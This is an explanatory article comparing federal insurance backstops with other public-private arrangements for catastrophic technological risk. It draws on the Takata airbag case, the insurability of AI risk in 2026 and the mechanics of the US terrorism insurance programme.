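# Public-private partnerships for catastrophic technological risk, compared with federal insurance backstops

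## What is a federal insurance backstop, and what other partnerships are there?

A federal insurance backstop is a legal commitment by the US government, made before any disaster, to pay part of the losses above what private insurers bear. The United States has one for terrorism, and others have been proposed for homes, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence (AI). A backstop is one form of public-private partnership, a standing arrangement in which government and private firms divide the work or the cost of managing a risk. Some partnerships pay for losses in other ways. Others aim to prevent disasters by having the government license private inspectors, test products together with their makers, or order vaccines and other defences in advance. Choosing among these arrangements is hardest when a loss may be catastrophic, meaning larger than the responsible firm and its insurers can pay.

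### The Takata airbag failure

Takata, a Japanese company that was once the world's second-largest airbag maker, used an ammonium nitrate compound in its inflators that became volatile with age and long exposure to heat, and some inflators exploded. Authorities around the world ordered the recall of about 100 million inflators. When Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, its liabilities were $15 billion by one estimate, according to Fortune's *Airbag Maker Takata Files for Bankruptcy in Japan* (2017). Its market value earlier that month was $360 million (Fortune, 2017). A US parts supplier agreed to buy the working business for $1.6 billion.

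Others paid most of Takata's bill. Carmakers had already paid most of the replacement costs, and Honda, Takata's biggest customer, expected trouble recovering most of what it was owed. A US court ordered Takata to pay $975 million in restitution. Of this, $850 million was for carmakers and $125 million for injured people who had not yet settled, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the US road safety regulator had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States alone by September 2024.

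Takata could most easily have prevented this. It admitted that it gave customers false test data from 2000 to 2015, and its senior executives knew of the fraud years before the company disciplined anyone, according to the Justice Department. Carmakers might have run more of their own tests, or a regulator might have sent inspectors into the laboratory. A large insurance fund would have helped the injured, but it would not have stopped the false data unless its managers had also checked the tests.

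### How insurance divides a loss

Suppose a firm with assets of $100 million runs a plant that has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion. On average, the plant causes $10 million of harm a year. An insurer sells the firm a policy that covers losses between $10 million and $210 million. The firm must bear the first $10 million itself, and this amount is called its retention (or, in an ordinary policy, a deductible). The insurer expects to pay out $200 million once in a hundred years, or $2 million a year on average, so the premium, the price of the policy, has to be higher than $2 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets* explains that premiums also cover running costs and compensate shareholders for the risk of an unexpectedly bad year.

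The insurer may not want to lose $200 million in an afternoon. It keeps the first $50 million and buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for the other $150 million. Each band of loss with its own payer is a layer, and the whole accident now looks like this:

| Layer of the $1 billion loss | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The firm, as its retention |
| $10 million to $60 million | The insurer |
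| $60 million to $210 million | The reinsurer |
| $210 million to $300 million | The firm, out of its last $90 million, until it is bankrupt |
| $300 million to $1 billion | The victims |

A federal backstop would put government money into the layers above $210 million. So would an indemnity, which is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal liabilities. If the government indemnified the firm for everything above $210 million, it would owe $790 million after an accident, which averages out to $7.9 million a year. People tend to say "backstop" when the government covers insurers and "indemnity" when it covers the firm directly, but the two overlap.

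Insurers are often unwilling to sell the upper layers of coverage, particularly when losses are correlated, meaning that one cause can affect many policyholders at once. The firm may not want to buy them either. The standard explanation comes from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who has $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm can lose only the $30,000, and so will treat the larger liability like the smaller one. Full insurance is a bad bargain for them, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on somebody else. In Shavell's other example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

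Suppose a safety system at the invented plant costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of the accident, reducing expected harm to the public by $5 million a year. An uninsured firm with only $100 million to lose would reduce its own expected losses by $500,000 a year, so it would not buy the system. This is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2005) later examined two remedies, requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets and requiring them to buy liability insurance.

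Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. If the firm has full cover at a fixed premium, the safety system saves it nothing. If the insurer can see the system and cuts the premium by the expected saving, the firm will install it. The firm's incentive therefore depends largely on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's account, insurers can cheaply verify that a safety device is in place but may not know how well a utility trains its operators. Insurers also use retentions, limits on cover and policy conditions to keep some of the risk with the customer.

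How often insurance makes firms more careful on balance is disputed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews the literature and finds strong evidence from environmental liability that firms take less care when they could not pay the full damages they might owe, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the article does report sceptics' examples, including insurers that underpriced risk to win customers. It limits its claim to accidents, since nobody can insure their own deliberate wrongdoing. Takata is therefore a difficult case for using insurance to prevent harm. The company gave Honda false test data, and an insurer that priced the risk from that data would have been misled too.

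### Bailouts, subsidies and loan guarantees

People use the word "backstop" loosely in public debate, as in a 2025 discussion about OpenAI that concerned loan guarantees and bailouts rather than insurance. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that a government "backstop" could help attract investment in AI data centres. She meant loan guarantees, which would have let the company and its investors borrow more cheaply, and she retracted the idea within days, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", Tom's Hardware (2025) reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees and that taxpayers should not rescue firms that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI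 Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

Under a loan guarantee, the government pays a lender when a borrower defaults, even if no one was hurt. The usual cause is a failed business. An insurance backstop pays for harm from a defined kind of disaster, and the money goes to victims or to the insurers that have paid them.

A bailout comes after the event, when Congress decides whom to help and how generously. Firms can anticipate this help, and Trout calls the resulting loss of caution "charity hazard." The Congressional Budget Office also notes that households and businesses buy less insurance when they think the government will step in. This is one of the better arguments for a backstop. If the government is going to pay anyway, it is better off setting the retention and conditions beforehand, while it can still demand something in return.

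Whether a backstop is also a subsidy depends on its price. If the firm in the example paid the government $7.9 million a year for the top layer, there would be no subsidy on average. If it paid $2 million, the subsidy would be $5.9 million a year, even in the many years without an accident. The federal terrorism programme charges no premium in advance, but the law requires the government to recover most of its outlays afterwards through a charge on commercial policyholders. Other federal programmes protect taxpayers less well. The Congressional Budget Office found that in crop insurance, private companies keep most of the premiums from low-risk farms and pass most of the risk on high-risk farms to the government, so sharing the risk costs taxpayers more than bearing all of it would.

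A government can also lend insurers money that they must repay. The G7's *High-Level Framework for Public-Private Insurance Programmes against Natural Hazards* (2024) distinguishes a backstop that permanently takes over losses from one that lends insurers cash to get through a bad year. Lending limits the public's exposure, but insurers will probably raise premiums sharply just after a disaster to repay the loans.

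The idea has critics even within the insurance business. In 2026 the Hamilton Project, part of the Brookings Institution, proposed a federal reinsurer for home insurance named US Re, which would draw on the government's ability to borrow. A vice president of an insurers' trade association replied that US Re would not address the real causes of high prices, according to Insurance Journal's *Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?* (2026). The same criticism applies to technology, because cheaper insurance does not make a product safer.

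### Other ways to divide the work

The first four rows below list alternatives in which someone agrees to pay for losses, and the last five list alternatives meant to make losses rarer or smaller.

| Arrangement | What private firms do | What government does |
|---|---|---|
| Federal insurance backstop | Bear the lower layers | Pays part of the upper layers |
| Industry pool | Share the cost of one member's accident | Makes membership compulsory, and may cap liability |
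| Indemnity with a liability cap | Carry cover up to a fixed amount | Limits or pays the claims above it |
| Compensation fund | Often pay a levy | Sets the rules for claims, and may add money |
| Supervised self-regulation | Write and enforce rules for their own industry | Approves the rules and can overrule the industry |
| Licensed inspection | Check products or companies for a fee | Licenses the inspectors and can remove them |
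| Joint testing | Open their systems to testers | Supplies expertise and sometimes secret knowledge |
| Information sharing | Report failures and near misses | Collects the reports and protects those who make them |
| Purchase of defences | Develop and make them | Promises to buy before a market exists |

Real schemes combine these arrangements. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, combines a cap on the industry's liability with a pool that covers losses above the first layer of insurance. Those who pay for losses can also help prevent them. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments still adopt its model codes into law.

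That example comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that wants a similar mixture for AI. Its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends an incident database modelled on aviation's, licensed private organisations to verify AI systems, and a federal backstop that Congress would prepare, then introduce in stages. CSIS argues that the other recommendations depend on the database because insurers cannot price a risk without records of how often losses happen and how large they are. Insurers also cannot currently see how their customers use AI or whether the safety controls exist, and a backstop alone would not give them this information.

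### Insurance programme or public compensation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, compares two ways for governments to pay for catastrophe losses in *A framework for examining government-supported financial protection to respond to large-scale catastrophes*, part of a report it presented in March 2026. The first is a public-private insurance programme, a category that includes backstops. The second is public compensation and financial assistance, such as grants, loans or tax relief for people hit by a disaster.

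In an insurance programme, the people who stand to benefit pay premiums in advance, whereas government compensation usually comes out of general taxation. An insurance programme must also pay policyholders what it promised, so a bank can rely on that cover when it lends. A government can change or withdraw a promise of compensation, especially a temporary one. This uncertainty is bad for victims, but it lets officials direct money to the worst hit, or to needs that nobody foresaw. Compensation also leaves private insurers out, and may discourage people from buying the insurance that is available.

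The OECD concludes that insurance programmes suit risks that recur fairly often and that would otherwise hold back lending and investment. It prefers compensation for very rare events with uncertain effects, partly because a reserve fund could tie up money needed elsewhere for generations, while borrowing after the event spreads the cost over time.

By that reasoning, most technological catastrophes would call for compensation after the event. But the OECD wrote its framework mainly for damage to property, with floods, cyberattacks and epidemics in mind. The source of the money matters more for technological risk than for floods, because a technology company, unlike a flooded homeowner, can cause the disaster. If taxpayers compensate the victims and the company pays nothing, it loses one of its reasons to be careful.

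### Six tests

Under the G7 framework, insurance programmes should provide broad and affordable cover, use private capacity, limit the public's exposure and encourage people to reduce risk. These aims suggest three tests for comparing partnerships. The first is whether a partnership gives somebody both a reason and the means to make a disaster less likely. Honda, for example, had every reason to want sound inflators, but it had false data. The second is how much money reaches victims, how soon and how reliably. The third is the average cost to taxpayers over many years, including the rare years with catastrophic losses. The terrorism programme had never paid a claim by the time of the Congressional Budget Office's report, but that does not show that the promise cost taxpayers nothing.

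Technology adds further tests, including speed of set-up and accountability. Speed matters because products may change faster than institutions. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. Accountability means that someone answers for a bad decision and that someone outside the industry can correct it. CSIS is somewhat uncomfortable with letting insurers set safety standards, because voters cannot remove insurers and insurers need not consider anyone else's losses. But it argues that federal statutes on new technology often fail to pass, or are out of date when they do.

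The last test is whether a scheme helps against harm that money cannot repair. A fund that pays for new inflators and hospital bills cannot bring back the 28 people who died in the United States. A worse disaster might leave few people to compensate, or no institution able to pay them. A scheme limited to paying for losses is useful against such harm only to the extent that its premiums, retentions and conditions change what firms do beforehand.

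## Why do private insurers avoid catastrophic technological losses?

Private insurers cover dangerous activities, such as shipping oil, performing surgery and operating satellites, but they avoid a loss when they cannot estimate it, cannot see what the customer is doing to prevent it, or could not pay for it. Catastrophic losses from new technology often have all three problems. AI is a useful case to study because insurers are now deciding how much AI risk to cover.

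### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code. They wrote their report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank.

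| Criterion | What makes a risk insurable | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Few tools exist for checking how a system fails |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers could pay for the worst case | Faulty code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | The typical claim is moderate | Fines and damage to reputation may be large |
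| Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough to provide data | Data are scarce, though probably not for long |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes the price up |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
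| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Some output is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows cover and makes liability clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are unsettled |

The association graded each criterion green, yellow or red, with red for a violation of traditional insurability. CSIS reports three reds, five yellows and one green, but elsewhere in the same paper it says that AI fails three criteria and is at risk on "the other six", which seems to count the green one as a problem. CSIS also gives two different lists of the failures. Both include maximum loss and information asymmetry, but the third is average loss in one and loss frequency in the other. The original supports average loss, because Jia and colleagues single it out along with the other two and expect losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term. They also call their ratings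 subjective and open to debate, so the claim that AI fails three of nine criteria is expert opinion.

The conclusion about average loss seems the weakest. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS lists 812 Canadian dollars for an airline chatbot's bad advice, $25 million for a fraud at the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. CSIS attributes all four to AI confidently generating false content, but criminals used a deepfake to defraud Arup, and Anthropic's settlement was about copyright. An insurer could price fraud, defamation and copyright separately, as it does for other businesses.

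Information asymmetry is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Insurers often did not know whether a customer used AI at all. The customers keenest to buy may also be the riskiest, a problem insurers call adverse selection. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses and found stronger demand among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures. If an insurer cannot tell these firms from the others, it has to charge everyone more, and the safer firms may then drop out.

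### Why correlation matters

An insurer's maximum possible loss depends largely on whether its customers' losses are correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $100 million. On average, it should expect ten losses a year, costing $1 billion in total, so it must charge each firm at least $1 million a year. This average is the same whether or not the losses are correlated.

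If the losses are independent, the yearly total stays fairly close to $1 billion. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3.15 losses ($315 million). More than 20 losses, costing over $2 billion, would occur in fewer than one year in 500.

If all 1,000 firms instead rely on the same AI model, which fails either for everyone or for no one, the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. The standard deviation is now about $10 billion, more than 30 times larger than when the losses were independent. Adding customers would let independent losses partly cancel out, but here it only increases what the insurer owes in the bad year.

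The insurer needs the money before the bad year comes. Suppose investors want an extra 5% a year for capital they might lose. If losses are independent, the insurer can add $1 billion of capital to its $1 billion of premiums and cover its losses in almost any year, which costs each firm another $50,000. If losses are shared, it needs $99 billion of capital, which costs nearly $5 billion a year. Each firm's premium would rise from about $1.05 million to almost $6 million, for a policy that pays out $1 million a year on average. Many firms would refuse to buy it, particularly those that could go bankrupt instead of paying their victims.

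The real AI market lies between these extremes. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), over 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. If the 1,000 firms were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the standard deviation of total losses would be about $5.7 billion. That is lower than if every firm used the same model, but still 18 times the figure for independent losses.

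Insurers cover hurricanes, even though one storm can damage thousands of buildings at once, because they can spread the risk across places that the same storm won't hit, such as Florida and Japan. Jia and colleagues warn that an AI model's failures, by contrast, could spread quickly around the world and affect many types of insurance at the same time. Insurers faced a similar problem with terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and withdrew much of their cover.

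Contracts between AI companies and their customers may add to the problem. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, CSIS reports, and other providers have similar terms. Several providers protect customers against intellectual property claims. For most other harms, though, a faulty model could lead to thousands of claims against the businesses that used it, and each business would turn to its own insurer.

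### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most AI cover is accidental. It comes from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. For example, a product liability policy may pay for a crash by a driverless car, and an employment policy may pay when a hiring tool discriminates, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). An insurer that didn't consider AI when setting the premium has charged nothing for these risks.

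Customers may not know which losses their insurance covers. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of firms with over 50 employees believed they already had cover for generative AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions. It found that policies explicitly cover some losses, exclude others and don't mention the rest.

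Insurers are now preparing to end some of the silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, published six forms in July 2025 that let insurers exclude generative AI. One removes cover for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and another removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Some insurers have drafted broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because somebody alleged that AI was involved.

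The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI damages, and CSIS says that over 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions during the year. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. These records are counted by state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states could appear 40 times.

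An insurer that gets permission to use an AI exclusion won't necessarily add it to its policies. AIG says it has no current plans to use the exclusions it filed. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* calls the rollout so far limited, and advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions that don't mention AI but could still apply to it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. So far, insurers have mostly gained the option to exclude AI losses, and the next few rounds of renewals will show how many use it.

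Another CSIS figure overstates how far insurers have retreated. CSIS counts 112 combinations of AI harm and insurance type in a Geneva Association table and finds 90 of them excluded, largely because each type of insurance covers only certain harms. An employment policy, for example, wouldn't be expected to pay for a patent dispute, whether or not AI was involved. Product and general liability policies still cover bodily injury, and cyber policies still cover privacy breaches. The worrying cases are harms that no policy covers, which number far fewer than 90.

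Large policies for AI risks are scarce. The reinsurer Munich Re sells policies that cover up to $50 million in losses from AI model errors, and CSIS estimates that specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount. In more established types of insurance, such as property and marine cargo, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover.

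OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. A captive can buy reinsurance from outsiders, but any risk it keeps stays with the parent. If a disaster bankrupts the parent, the captive's funds may be all that is left to compensate victims.

Anthropic warned investors in the registration statement for its public share offering that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the National Law Review reports. The company added that it might be unable to buy some AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects such an incident. The warning is still notable because Anthropic has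 so much money to spend on insurance and doubts that it can buy enough.

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. It uses the filings to sort insurers' responses into exclusions, changes to existing policies, explicit cover and silence. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, while the lawsuits were concentrated in intellectual property. Insurers would therefore form rather different expectations from past incidents than from court cases. RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across types of insurance.

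The filings came from the admitted market, which consists of state-licensed insurers whose policy forms regulators usually review. Specialist insurers outside that market often take on unusual risks first, and they generally do not have to file their policy wording. RAND's method is therefore good at detecting exclusions in standard policies but probably misses some new coverage.

Much of the other evidence comes from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, led the report by Trout and colleagues. The co-authors include employees of insurers, of Aon, and of Fathom and AVERI, two organisations that promote independent checks on AI. Some people in the industry consider the company's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic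 AI Risks* (2026). The Geneva Association speaks for insurers, and its finding that over two-thirds of businesses would pay at least 10% more for AI cover suits their interests, though the association advises caution about that number. These interests are a reason to discount the forecasts of demand, but they matter less for the evidence on policy limits, because a company that sells AI insurance has little reason to understate how much cover it can offer.

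### Will the market grow as cyber insurance did?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey (2026) predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that policies that do not mention AI already cover much of this liability, and that the small amount of explicit AI cover will grow. Cyber insurance also began with small, narrow policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want courts and insurers to treat each category of AI harm separately, so that a problem with one need not affect the rest.

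Private insurers can probably cover ordinary losses from AI, and some losses, such as an airline's liability for a chatbot's bad advice, are small enough for a company to pay without insurance. Much larger losses also seem manageable. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, a 2026 study by Martin Eling, who also contributed to the Geneva Association's report, concludes that insurers can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, along with some liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI.

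The main objection, even for ordinary losses, is that the technology changes too quickly for insurers to learn from claims. Insurers usually start with small policies, collect claims data and expand as they learn. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Three years of claims would mostly describe systems no longer in use. They suggest that insurers test each system before covering it and base the price on the results. That could work for errors that show up in testing, and it would give insurers some of the information they lack. Trout and colleagues believe that explicit policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates. This is an ambitious target, at least twenty times the current top limit for specialist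 cover.

The comparison with cyber insurance supports Abraham and Sharkey much less for catastrophic losses. A market with revenue of $16.6 billion a year would need about six years to pay for the $100 billion loss in the example above, even with no other claims or costs. Cyber insurance has grown, but there are still calls for a federal backstop against the largest attacks. Private insurers also have not always met the need for coverage when a new form of liability appeared. For example, they would not fully cover nuclear accidents, so Congress intervened.

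A market can also grow while excluding catastrophes. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to write clear AI policies but to exclude, for now, accumulated losses that they cannot cover, such as those from a failure at the company that supplied the model. An insurer that follows this advice can sell thousands of useful policies and still owe nothing when a shared model fails. Abraham and Sharkey's prediction would then come true for most claims, but the $100 billion event would remain uninsured. Eling similarly considers failures that affect many organisations at once much harder to insure. Kalinich's estimate has the same limit, because he worries about a single mistake by an AI provider causing 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

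How much this matters depends partly on how likely such an event is, which nobody has the data to estimate. Bloomberg Law suggests that most AI incidents could be severe without being catastrophic, and that insurance may become largely irrelevant if the harm is civilisation-scale. Between these extremes, with losses from perhaps half a billion dollars to hundreds of billions, victims could still make claims and courts could still hear them. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers' reaction could make a disaster in this range worse. In their worst case, an event with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the economy several trillion, because it sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover from unrelated businesses.

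## How do government backstops for terrorism insurance work?

Until September 11, 2001, US commercial property and liability policies generally did not exclude terrorism, so most covered it without naming it, as many now cover AI. The attacks that day cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds of that, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) from the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the US Treasury that helps run the government's terrorism insurance programme. After the attacks, insurers and reinsurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies.

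Insurers paid the claims from September 11, but they could not estimate the chance of another attack because it depended on people who were trying to be unpredictable. A trade association of mutual insurers still calls terrorism "fundamentally an uninsurable risk" for this reason, and because one attack could cost so much.

The exclusions soon affected other businesses. Lenders often require terrorism cover on commercial buildings, so an owner without it could have trouble borrowing. Congress feared the shortage of cover would delay construction and property sales and raise rents, so it passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. The programme was meant to last three years, while private insurers worked out how to price the risk. Congress has renewed it four times, and it now expires on December 31, 2027.

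### The US programme step by step

The Act requires insurers that sell the main kinds of commercial insurance to offer customers cover for terrorism on much the same terms as their cover for other causes of loss. According to APPA, a trade body for publicly owned electric utilities, an insurer whose policy pays for accidental fires, for example, must also offer to pay for fires that terrorists start. The insurer sets the price, within state law, and the customer can refuse the cover.

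Insurers' duty to offer terrorism coverage applies to property, general liability, workers' compensation and several smaller kinds of insurance, but not to professional liability or reinsurance. The Federal Insurance Office notes that insurers can exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where state law allows. The government reimburses insurers only for what they owe their customers, so if a policy excludes a biological attack, the backstop pays nothing for it. Workers' compensation is different, because state law requires it to cover terrorism and doesn't let insurers exclude the most extreme causes of loss.

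After an attack, the Treasury Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security and decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, and it must cause damage in the United States, with narrow exceptions for aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions. It must also be part of an effort to coerce the population or influence the government, so an industrial accident cannot qualify, however large. The Secretary cannot certify an act that causes less than $5 million of insurance losses. Acts in a war that Congress has declared do not qualify, except for workers' compensation.

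After an attack is certified, the government pays only if the industry's insured losses from certified attacks in that calendar year reach $200 million, an amount known as the programme trigger. Each insurer must first cover a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned in the previous year from the kinds of insurance in the programme. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

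Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in eligible premiums last year, and a certified attack costs it $700 million. Its deductible is $200 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million, which is $400 million. The insurer pays the other $100 million plus its deductible, or $300 million in all, and it can buy private reinsurance for any part of this.

The trigger matters more to small insurers. Suppose one with $100 million of premiums loses $60 million in an attack that costs the whole industry $150 million. Its loss is three times its $20 million deductible, but the government pays nothing because the industry's total is below $200 million. If other insurers had lost another $60 million, the small insurer would have received $32 million. The original programme had no trigger. Congress introduced one of $50 million for 2006 and raised it in stages to $200 million, the level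 since 2020.

The programme covers up to $100 billion of insured losses a year, including the shares paid by insurers and the government. Above that amount, the government pays nothing, and insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing more. Policyholders would bear the remaining losses unless Congress chose to help them.

### Who repays the government

Since insurers pay nothing in advance, the government gets its money back through recoupment, a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. The Federal Insurance Office explains that the surcharge applies to every policy in the eligible kinds of insurance, even if the customer declined terrorism cover, and that every insurer must collect it, even one that received no federal money.

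How much the Treasury must recover depends on a threshold, the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. For 2026 it is $58.7 billion. If insurers' own payments for the year are below the threshold, the Treasury must collect 140% of the difference or of the amount it paid out, whichever is smaller. The Secretary decides whether to recover any federal payments beyond that difference.

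In the $700 million loss example, if no other insurer received federal money, the Treasury would collect $560 million to recover the $400 million it paid. Insurers earned $327 billion from eligible policies in 2025, so the surcharge would be less than 0.2% of one year's premiums, or about $17 for a business that pays $10,000.

Taxpayers may bear more of the cost after a very large attack. Suppose insured losses reach $90 billion, of which insurers pay $50 billion and the government $40 billion. The insurers' share is $8.7 billion below the threshold, so the Treasury must collect 140% of that shortfall, or about $12.2 billion, from policyholders. It may choose not to recover the other $31.3 billion. By contrast, insured losses from an attack as costly as September 11 would barely exceed the threshold, so policyholders would eventually repay almost all of the federal money.

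The threshold follows premiums and has risen from $48.5 billion in 2024. Each insurer's deductible also grows with premiums. The private share of losses from any given attack therefore tends to increase every year without action by Congress.

### The Ashburn scenario

Because there are no real claims to study, the Treasury asks insurers each year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. The 2026 scenario was a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted the cloud services running on them. Insurers estimated total insured losses of about $14.6 billion, of which the government would pay about $4.8 billion.

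| Who pays (in $ billions) | Foreign specialist insurers | Captives | Larger US insurers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | 2.66 | 0.90 | 1.44 | 4.99 |
| Their reinsurers, within the deductibles | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.42 | 3.52 |
| Federal government | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.10 | 4.85 |
| Insurers and reinsurers, above the deductibles | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 1.22 |
| Total | 5.63 | 4.72 | 4.23 | 14.58 |

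The private sector would at first pay two-thirds of the bill. Because this amount would be far below the $58.7 billion threshold, the Treasury would have to recover 140% of its whole outlay, or about $6.8 billion. This is roughly 2% of one year's eligible premiums.

In this scenario, captives would receive 46% of the federal money, although they earn only about 5% of eligible premiums. This is because an insurer's deductible depends on its premiums, while its losses depend on what is in the insured building. A captive may collect modest premiums and still insure one very expensive site. Larger US insurers earned $254 billion of eligible premiums in 2025, so their deductibles add up to about $51 billion, and many of them would not lose enough to receive federal money. All commercial policyholders would then share the surcharge, so a restaurant would help repay federal money that went to a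 much larger company's captive.

The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, had a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Insured losses were about $1.5 billion, and the government paid $281 million, nearly all of it to captives and none to larger US insurers.

Actual losses in Ashburn could well be higher than estimated, because the Treasury did not ask small insurers for estimates and left out liability claims, which by one estimate made up 12% of the insured losses from September 11. Cyber losses make up nearly nine-tenths of the estimated loss, and it is disputed how readily the Treasury Secretary could certify a cyberattack as an act of terrorism.

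### Almost 24 years without a claim

The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism under the programme or paid an insurer, although the country has suffered terrorist attacks since 2002, as APPA points out. Insurers earned an estimated $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, and captives another $13.1 billion, according to the Federal Insurance Office.

The programme has succeeded most clearly in making cover available. In 2003, 27% of commercial policies included terrorism cover, and by 2006 about 60% did. In 2025 the figure was 76%, excluding workers' compensation policies, which always include it. The cover is also cheap. When insurers charge for it within a broader policy, it costs 2% to 3% of the total premium, and in about 31% of the market (measured by premiums) they include it free.

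Counting policies overstates terrorism coverage, because small businesses hold most policies. In 2025, policies with terrorism cover accounted for 56% of premiums but only 41% of the total amount of property insured, down from 51% a year earlier. The office can't say whether the drop is related to terrorism or just reflects the wider insurance market.

It is also hard to tell how much of the availability is due to the backstop. The broker Aon told the Treasury that prices for property terrorism insurance have fallen by about 80% since the programme began. But the comparison starts when the market was at its worst, and prices would probably have come down somewhat anyway as the shock wore off. Aon also sells insurance and wants Congress to renew the programme.

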